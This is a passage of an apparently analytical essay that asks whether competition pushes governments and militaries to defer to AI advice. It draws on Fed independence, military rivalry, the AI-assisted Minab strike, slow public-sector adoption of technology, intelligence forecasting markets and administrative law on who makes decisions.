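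The US Federal Reserve's independence came to depend on a court case. President Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates. That August, he said he was removing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. Governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay, because Trump hadn't given her proper notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

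This was a narrow victory. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the court had not decided whether Trump could lawfully remove Cook for cause, which would depend on facts the lower courts still had to establish (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump’s Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*). Trump promised to take further action immediately.

On the same day, the court ruled against Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause. It held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Fed (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The reasoning extends to the agencies that oversee product safety and labour relations. American law still protects the experts who set interest rates, but no longer protects those who make many other kinds of policy. If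 competition made overruling experts too damaging for governments, one would expect presidents to leave those agencies alone, yet Trump fought in court for the right to control them.

### How AI advice would differ

Governments have delegated much less of their power over taxes and spending, although politicians are tempted to put the next election first there too. According to Fernández-Albertos, the economist Allan Drazen thinks this is because interest groups can roughly agree on what far-sighted monetary policy looks like, but not on what a far-sighted budget looks like. Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, also treats delegation as a way for governments to make credible commitments. In *Unelected Power*, he argues that legislatures should delegate only where they can set a clear goal, and that unelected officials shouldn't make major choices about who gains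 and who loses. A 2% inflation target can meet that standard, but an AI adviser to the whole government would make many recommendations that can't, such as whether to sacrifice a marsh for a railway.

Parliaments can also check a central bank's results fairly easily. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and New Zealand's 1989 law allowed the government to dismiss a governor who missed the agreed target. No similar number exists for an adviser that covers pensions, policing and foreign policy.

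Even a narrow mandate doesn't always keep experts out of politics. During the euro crisis, the European Central Bank made some of its support conditional on national governments' budgets, which gave it influence over taxes and spending that no treaty had assigned to it. An AI adviser whose work already included taxes and spending wouldn't have to exceed its mandate to have such influence.

Central bankers are named people who vote, publish their reasons and answer questions in parliament, so researchers can study whose interests they serve. The political scientist Christopher Adolph followed the careers of 600 monetary policymakers in 20 countries. Those who came from the financial industry favoured tighter policy than those from the public sector, partly because they hoped to work in finance again. He estimated that their backgrounds affected monetary policy about as much as the bank's legal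 independence did. To find a similar bias in an AI system, researchers would need different evidence, such as how its maker trained it and who paid for the work. A parliamentary committee could question the system, but to hold anyone responsible it would have to summon the minister who followed the advice or the company that supplied it.

Legislatures can usually take back the power they give central banks. Paul Volcker, who chaired the Fed in the 1980s, said "the Congress created us and the Congress can uncreate us." The European Central Bank is much harder to change, because every EU member state would have to agree. If competition made AI advice compulsory in practice, parliament would have no law to repeal, because ministers would already have the legal right to refuse the advice. A vote to confirm that right would not reduce the disadvantages of refusing.

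## Do military rivals compel each other to defer to AI?

If competition forces governments to defer to AI anywhere, it should be in war. A country that loses a war may not get another chance, whereas a party that loses an election can win the next one, and Turkey's president had time to reverse his interest rate policy before the currency collapsed. War can also move much faster than elections or bond markets, so an army that stops to check its AI's advice may lose before it finishes.

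### No second chance and no time to check

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because there is no authority above states, a state that falls behind can't count on rescue, so each tries to keep its power relative to its rivals. They warn that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could gain a "strategic monopoly" and do as it liked with the others. A finance ministry can watch a neighbour try AI advice for five years before copying it, but if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a defence ministry that waited that long might leave its country unable to resist a rival.

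The speed of weapons puts separate pressure on militaries to defer to AI. Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying at 700 metres a second. The crew has about 43 seconds to respond. Software recommends whether to fire at each approaching object, and it is right 95 times out of 100. An officer who checks every recommendation would correct three of the five mistakes, but she would decide too late in one case out of five. The crew would then make the right decision in time in only about 78 cases out of 100, compared with 95 if they followed the software without checking, so her checks would make the ship more likely to sink.

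This version of the argument doesn't need premise 5, that officials can't tell which recommendations to reject. The officer could tell quite well if she checked them, but she doesn't have time.

Armed forces already defer to computers in some tasks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and pilots who correct it are more likely to crash. The navy instructs pilots in its manual to "remain out of the loop" and monitor the launch.

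Fast automatic judgements can also be fatal. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistook a British jet and an American one for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

### Do states that fall behind die?

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued, much as Milton Friedman did about businesses, that states that follow "accepted and successful practices" tend to rise and states that don't "fall by the wayside". His argument relies on this selection, as Mearsheimer (2009) explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, and doesn't assume that leaders reason well.

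One of the best examples of such imitation is the spread of the general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who plan campaigns and advise commanders. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with the help of its general staff, and within a few decades most other great powers had one too.

There is less evidence that states die if they fail to keep up. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *How States Die* (Kinstler, 2026) reports that 66 of the 207 states in her data up to 2000 had died, most of them violently. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) writes that one state died every three years on average from 1816 to 1945. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so even then the average state had only about a 1 in 200 chance of dying in a given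 year.

Conquest of whole states has been rare since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts some occupations as violent state deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States did not want either country's territory. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

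Fazal's book *State Death* finds that states' survival depended largely on geography and on changing norms about conquest, so bad decisions were not the main reason states died. States between two rivals were in the most danger. Austria, Prussia and Russia, for example, divided Poland among themselves in the late 18th century. Good advice might have helped Poland, but it couldn't have changed Poland's location. The norm that has protected states since 1945 may be weakening, though. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) cites Fazal's warning of a "death of a thousand cuts" and points to Russia's annexations in Ukraine and President Trump's talk of acquiring Greenland and Canada.

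Governments fall more easily than states. Argentina's military rulers lost power after losing the Falklands war in 1982, and American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, but both countries still exist. Leaders therefore have more reason to fear defeat than Fazal's figures suggest. Even so, Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years after the coalition expelled his army from Kuwait.

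Rivals don't copy every useful innovation either. In a 2010 book, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, describes his cases. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so most countries have preferred to threaten them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose to rely on an alliance with the United States. Past success can also slow change. Al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

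AI advice costs far less than an aircraft carrier, because many countries can rent the same commercial models. Reorganising an army to use it is harder than buying it. To gain much speed from AI, an army has to let junior officers or software act without waiting for a general. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects moving first to bring only a limited advantage in most uses of AI, and thinks armies could need to reorganise considerably to use it well. On his theory, many armies will buy AI but fewer will rebuild their chain of command around it. Other countries may use decoys and false data against a rival's AI, much as they used submarines against carriers.

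### How governments argue from rivalry

American and Chinese leaders argue mostly from anticipation of what a rival might do next. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (US Department of War, 2026). Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

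His memo tells officials to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. It sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Under the memo, military exercises that make no serious use of AI face a budget review. One project covers AI support for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

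Hegseth gave no example of an army that lost because it adopted AI too slowly. He also didn't order commanders to accept AI recommendations. But officials are to rank AI projects by speed and impact, which gives the officers who run them less reason to stop and check. Annett and Giordano describe the push as a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority" in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

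China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap" and admitted that Chinese forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In October 2022, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The Chinese government wanted to hurry because China was behind, whereas Hegseth's reason for hurrying was that the United States was ahead. Leaders who hurry whether they are ahead or behind are unlikely to slow down when the evidence changes.

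### The Iran war and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested how to attack and with which weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

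On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The Pentagon's internal review blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staff cuts to these causes, so the article's headline is too simple in naming only AI.

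Reports conflict on what the AI did. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and "does not directly create targets". Semafor's sources blamed people who had relied on old information. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was missed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not done so by late November.

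Military and company leaders agree that people make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

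A human decision is a poor safeguard if the human relies on the same outdated record as the software. Kahn thinks that, because of automation bias, putting a person "in the loop" creates a false sense of security.

Iran doesn't seem to have forced anyone to defer to AI at Minab. Checking 1,000 targets for two hours each would have taken 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 analysts. That is a lot of work for one day, but the attackers chose when to start the war, so analysts could have checked fixed sites like the school weeks earlier. Striking quickly may have kept Iranian forces from hiding or scattering, but this was no reason to skip the checks beforehand.

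Maven may also have been faster than human analysts without being more accurate. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then. Still, a Ukrainian drone developer told the newspaper that automatic targeting would catch less than half of the targets, because the Russians camouflage them. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so if pressure alone made people defer to AI, one would expect to see them do so there.

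The mistake at Minab killed Iranian children and damaged America's reputation, but the United States didn't lose a battle because of it. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* cites unnamed officials who defended a wider rollout of Maven by arguing that targeting in the campaign, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without the system. If this account is right, military competition can spread a system that helps win battles while doing little to correct mistakes that kill civilians.

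### Advice on whether to fight

Maven helped plan strikes, but no public evidence shows that an AI system recommended the war. Leaders usually have much longer to decide whether to fight than commanders have to plan a strike. Russia massed troops near Ukraine for months before invading in February 2022. With almost no military disadvantage, President Vladimir Putin could have spent another week questioning the forecast of a quick victory. He badly underestimated Ukrainian resistance but was still in power four years later.

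A leader can also gain a great deal by overriding bad advice. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb Soviet missile sites in Cuba. After several days of discussion, he chose a naval blockade. American officials learned only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

But a leader with time to think may still find that his advisers have left him only one plan. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II hoped that Britain and France would stay out of the war and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole German army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a move. The Kaiser's hope proved false that evening, so the dispute changed nothing. A general who had worked on the railway plans later argued that the army could have turned east, but the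 Kaiser had no way to check Moltke's claim. A president whose AI system had planned every detail of a campaign could be in the same position.

Fear of manipulation gives leaders another reason not to defer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could generate elaborate deceptions to hide a country's intentions or capabilities. If a government always follows one system, an enemy only has to fool that system, perhaps with fake radar signals or forged messages. The government is also easier to predict than if it sometimes overrode the system.

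Leaders also want to keep command. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders. Because the Party watches its own generals this closely, it is unlikely to let software decide when China goes to war.

According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru in November 2024. The statement doesn't provide for inspections or define control, so a president who approved every launch that software recommended would arguably comply. But people can matter even when they have only minutes to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

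The promise is fairly easy to keep as long as some missile submarines would survive a first strike, because a president who can retaliate later doesn't have to launch immediately. AI could take that time away by creating the "transparent ocean" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which submarines can no longer hide. Leaders who expected to lose their missiles unless they fired at once would be under the same pressure as the warship's crew.

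### Which military decisions face the strongest pressure?

Competition puts the most pressure on militaries to defer to AI when delay is more dangerous than a mistake and bad decisions soon harm the side that makes them. Frequent decisions also help an AI system build a record that commanders can trust.

| Decision | Time usually available | How often results come back | Pressure to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
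| Shooting down incoming missiles | Seconds | Often, in tests and in war | Strong |
| Blocking a cyberattack | Seconds to hours | Daily | Strong |
| Striking moving targets | Minutes | Often in war | Strong if the enemy is equally fast |
| Striking fixed targets | Days to months | Often, but civilian deaths may stay hidden | Moderate |
| Planning a campaign | Weeks to months | A few times per war | Moderate |
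| Going to war | Weeks to months | Rarely | Weak |
| Using nuclear weapons | Minutes, or much longer if submarines are safe | Almost never | Weak unless a first strike could disarm the country |

Even under strong pressure, officials can decide some things in advance. Nobody can review each shot a missile-defence system takes at an incoming missile, but a defence minister can spend months deciding where the system may fire without permission, what it may fire at, and when it must stop. Rivalry will push her to loosen those rules, especially if she expects a surprise attack, but she can study the system's mistakes first.

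## Why do public bureaucracies adopt new technology slowly, and will AI advice be slow too?

A warship's crew can defer to software only because the navy has already installed it. Much of civilian government is still far from having such software in place, which weakens premise 3, that some of a government's rivals follow AI advice.

### What holds governments up

Governments find AI hard to buy. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials said they struggled to understand what AI would cost and to find technical experts who could judge the bids. The agencies also weren't systematically recording what they learned, so one could easily repeat another's mistakes.

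Government budgeting and security rules also suit software that changes slowly. American agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). To get money they can spend from October 2027, they had to start planning in about April 2026, before anyone knew which AI models would be on sale. An agency also needs a security authorisation to run a system, and a major change usually requires a new assessment. These procedures work for a payroll program that changes every few years, but AI companies release new models every few months.

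Old computer systems make it hard to give AI the information it needs. Computer Weekly reported that an estimated 28% of the British government's systems are out of date and can't be updated. In March 2025, 21 of the 72 riskiest systems still had no funding for repairs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee, which checks public spending for Parliament, also found long-standing barriers to sharing data between departments. An AI adviser on the pension age would ideally combine tax, health and employment records, so one department's unreadable database could spoil the forecast.

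Few people in government can fix these problems. About half of the digital and data jobs that the British civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, partly because companies pay more. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical job postings from American federal agencies since 2016 mentioned AI skills.

Other staff may have good reason to resist. Brookings suggests that the Trump administration made federal workers more hesitant about AI by linking it to job cuts. Unions can turn such worries into rules, as in New York, where a 2024 law they supported protects state employees from losing work to automated systems.

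Officials also get little credit for success. If AI took ten minutes off a form that two million people fill in, it would save them about 333,000 hours, but none of that would appear in the department's accounts. Failures are much easier to notice and can bring down a government, which buying software too slowly appears never to have done. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

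A government department that is slow to adopt new technology doesn't go bankrupt. An insurer with a bad claims system may lose customers, but people who need a passport can't get one from a competitor. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the cost is obvious.

### From the dynamo to the chatbot

Companies are often slow too. In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David described how American factories switched to electricity. Around 1900, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove every machine. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the work.

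A ministry could make the same mistake by adding an AI summary to a memo that still crosses nine desks.

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more widely, across 15 technologies and 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Useful machines can spread slowly even within a rich country. Only 4% of American farms had a tractor by 1920, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*.

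The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

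Their argument doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because the limits are outside the AI systems.

Their opponents reply that very capable AI could remove some of these limits itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this view, in which AI adapts to each organisation and solves its own deployment problems. This is plausible for some of the causes above, since an AI system could translate an old benefits program into modern code or help officials compare bids. But it couldn't approve the project's funding or take the blame for a leak of tax records, so the technical obstacles will probably shrink before the political ones.

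### How far governments had got by 2026

The United States publishes the most detailed count of government AI uses. Its civilian agencies reported 3,611 for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings found that, of the projects whose stage agencies gave, nearly 60% were still in pilot or at an earlier stage. Agencies had retired about 9%, which leaves roughly a third in full operation.

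The total number of reported uses is growing quickly, but part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. Brookings puts the rise since 2024 at 69%, and GovExec, which uses a lower figure for 2024, puts it at 105%. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and it told the news site FedScoop that this reflected a change in what it reported rather than a major change in its use of AI (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). On Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. The count also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where the pressure to adopt AI may be strongest.

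Most of these uses have little to do with policy advice. They include summaries of medical notes and a voice assistant for a call centre. The health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders on diversity, which helps him impose a policy he has already chosen.

By 2024, 37% of British government bodies that answered a survey had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, according to the National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*. A year later, the Public Accounts Committee still found little evidence of successful large-scale adoption. It asked the science department to calculate the cost of old systems and of leaving them in place. The department postponed its deadline from January to autumn 2026 because of the time needed "to put sufficient resource in place" (Beyond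 the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)).

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined 200 government uses of AI in a 2025 report, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. It found AI more common in public services and the courts than in policy evaluation. So governments seem slowest to adopt AI in roughly the area that the argument about AI advice depends on.

### The forecasts that American intelligence didn't use

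American intelligence agencies have already ignored a source of apparently better advice for a decade. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines why.

In 2010, the agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If a contract worth 1 point in the event of a test traded at 0.6, that implied a 60% chance of a test. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports.

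From 2010 to 2015, a second programme paid teams of researchers to compete at forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its volunteers to avoid common errors, put them in teams and gave more weight to the superforecasters' predictions. Its forecasts were even more accurate than the prediction market's.

Almost nobody used the results. One interviewee estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total, and no interviewee knew of any attempt to include the second programme's forecasts in one. The research agency that built the market looked for another office to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments, took it on and then handed it back. The research agency decided that running a finished system wasn't its job, and the money ran out in 2020.

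Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the obstacles and sorted their answers under five possible explanations. An answer could count towards more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
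| People didn't know or believe that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| The tools were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted a method they couldn't follow | 8% |

One interviewee said that in government, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Others thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes, or that senior analysts disliked a system that gave a junior's forecast the same weight as theirs. One former sceptic said they "truly did not know it was valuable at all".

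Decision-makers' lack of interest may be harder to fix. One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether something has a 20% or a 40% chance of happening. Another thought that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". If they are right, premise 1 can be true of forecasts without making much difference to policy.

The evidence that the market was better is not conclusive. *Too soon to tell* (2019) points out that the market's forecasters had volunteered, received regular feedback on their accuracy and could update their predictions, while analysts writing reports often had one chance before a deadline. Most interviewees also had some connection to forecasting projects, so they may have judged the market more favorably than their colleagues would have. But even if the market's advantage was smaller than it looked, two citations a year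 is very few for a tool that took analysts almost no effort to consult.

Competition didn't correct this. The agencies had foreign rivals throughout, but nobody could trace an American setback to an unread forecast, and no agency lost its budget over one. Most interviewees who blamed a lack of interest thought a powerful supporter could have solved the problem. One suggested analysts would start using the forecasts if some appeared in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

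Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement. Some of the others worried that analysts would treat this as a formality. If an AI system replaced the crowd, the requirement would come close to the third degree of deference, in which advice stands unless an official gives reasons for departing from it.

### One official needs no procurement

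AI advice may avoid much of this delay, because an official can get it without a decision by her department. An economist at the transport ministry can open a chatbot on her phone and ask whether to cancel the rail line. She doesn't need a tender or a connection to the ministry's databases, and nobody else has to know. The chatbot also explains its reasoning and answers follow-up questions, which neither forecasting programme did systematically. A minister could find its forecasts far more useful than a 40% probability with no explanation.

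ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but government institutions are adopting AI more slowly than the individuals who work in them. An official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the largest American agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees by the end of 2025, although most of the AI projects in the agencies' inventories weren't yet in full operation. All 30 British departments in a 2026 survey used AI, up from 81% a year earlier, but only 30% had told staff in general to use it (Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*). AI-written text also appeared in Swedish parliamentary motions with no mention of its source.

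Rules on using AI often come after people have already started using it. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament from Fianna Fáil, one of Ireland's governing parties, proposed limits on the use of AI in speeches and policy. One of them, Barry Andrews, had used AI to help write the draft guidelines (The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026)).

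Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish departments let civil servants use some AI tools but forbid using AI to write answers to members of parliament or journalists. Members and journalists face no such ban when they write the questions. Members had submitted more than 41,000 parliamentary questions by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025, and Burne (2026) reported in *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* that AI was behind the surge. If an answer takes two hours, the extra 12,000 questions would occupy nearly 30 people full time. The departments can hire more staff, answer late or drop the ban. This is a small example of competitive pressure to use AI, and the pressure exists even if AI's answers are no better than a civil servant's.

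Some bans last because a government can switch to a substitute. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to allow its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Agencies had listed Claude 25 times in their 2025 inventories, but they could turn to other companies' models, which is much easier than giving up AI advice altogether.

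An official with a chatbot still can't do everything an institution can. She may not be allowed to give it tax records or secret intelligence, so its advice on the pension age will rely on public data. Her colleague may ask a different model and get a different answer. Private use can easily bring a government to the second degree of deference, where AI is one source of advice among several, and officials can put AI's conclusions into a briefing without the minister's knowledge. But a system that puts its own deficit figure into every draft budget needs data, a contract and somebody in charge of it.

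### If every government is slow

A government's total delay matters less than how long it lags behind its rivals. Suppose again that following AI advice adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, and that two countries are otherwise identical.

| Rival starts in | This government starts in | Rival's lead in income, year 20 | Rival's lead in income, year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | Year 20 | 0% | 0% |
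| Year 5 | Year 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Year 5 | Year 20 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Year 5 | Never | 3.0% | 7.2% |

In this example, two governments that both wait 20 years put no competitive pressure on each other during that time. A government that starts 15 years late ends up 3% poorer than its rival, but the gap grows too slowly for most voters to notice, so the pressure to catch up is weak. Only a government that never starts keeps falling further behind.

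A rival's lead may also be hard to match. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), which is about companies, argues that when everyone can buy the same models, the results depend on how well each organisation can integrate them into its work. A finance ministry that rents the same AI system as its neighbour may still lack the neighbour's clean data and trained staff.

Delay can end suddenly, though. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes how organisations reluctant to change can rush to adopt a technology once they sense a competitive edge and fear missing out. Many of the obstacles are rules that a determined leader can waive, as Pete Hegseth showed when he told the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. In November 2026, only three months after Irish departments had confirmed their ban on AI-written answers, a paper prepared for ministers urged them to treat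 AI as a reason to rethink how government works (The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026).

A prime minister's closest rival, the leader of the opposition, can use AI advice sooner than the government can, because she has no old databases to repair and no security authorisation to wait for. She can ask an AI system to find the weakest point in the government's pension plan and use the answer in parliament that afternoon. She can't see the government's private data, so she may be wrong about the pension fund's finances. But the prime minister has to reply the same day, and the prime minister's own department may need a month to prepare an answer.

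## Does the law require a human to decide, and would that rule survive competition?

A prime minister who can't wait a month for her department's advice could sign whatever an AI system recommends, but the law might stop her. If courts struck down decisions that officials hadn't really made themselves, governments would have to keep real authority over policy, whatever their rivals did. Data protection law and AI law already limit how far software may make decisions about individuals, such as loan applicants. Limits on policy decisions would have to come from public law, which governs how officials use the powers of the state.

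### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person consents, but people must still have safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision.

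The word "solely" seems to make the rules easy to avoid. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, many AI systems are set up to recommend rather than decide because the British version applied only where no human intervened.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said it only provided information and its clients made the decisions. The court held that a credit score was itself a decision if lenders relied on it strongly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score had been calculated.

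In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who held real authority rather than formal authority. By the same test, a minister who never overrides her AI adviser would not be making the decisions. But the ruling relied on a factual finding about how banks behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so it might not cover an adviser whose recommendations officials reject fairly often. The ruling also applies only to decisions about particular people.

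Within that area, breaking Article 22 can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links the article to an €825 million fine against Uber.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. The listed uses include recruitment, welfare benefits, policing and the courts, but not advice to ministers on economic policy.

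### Who may use public power?

In Britain and other common-law countries, when a statute gives an official a choice, she must make it herself. She may not let someone else decide for her (acting under dictation) or bind herself to a rule she will never depart from (fettering her discretion). In 1970, the High Court in London overturned a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel. His policy was to refuse permission on good farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected, so the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A minister who announced that she would always follow an AI system would probably lose in court for the same reason.

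An official must also inform herself before deciding. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, traces this duty to a case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The education secretary had ordered the council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' help. He lost because he hadn't found out whether the council could do so. But in a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

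Australian courts have gone furthest in asking whether a minister actually thought about a decision. In a 1995 case, one judge said that a minister who had to consider a report could not "simply rely on an assessment" made by others. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court overturned two visa cancellations because the minister, who had spent 43 minutes on both cases together, had not engaged in an "active intellectual process". The judges also said that a minister may use accurate summaries, and that they would need clear evidence before finding that he hadn't thought about a case.

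The same court decided *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) later that year. For the purposes of the case, it accepted that in every visa refusal and cancellation since taking office, the minister had signed officials' draft reasons without changing a word. Moses Folau, who had lived in Australia since he was five, argued that the minister had therefore not personally decided to cancel his visa. He lost because a minister can adopt someone else's reasons as his own. In another case, the Federal Court of Australia found that about an hour was enough time for one decision.

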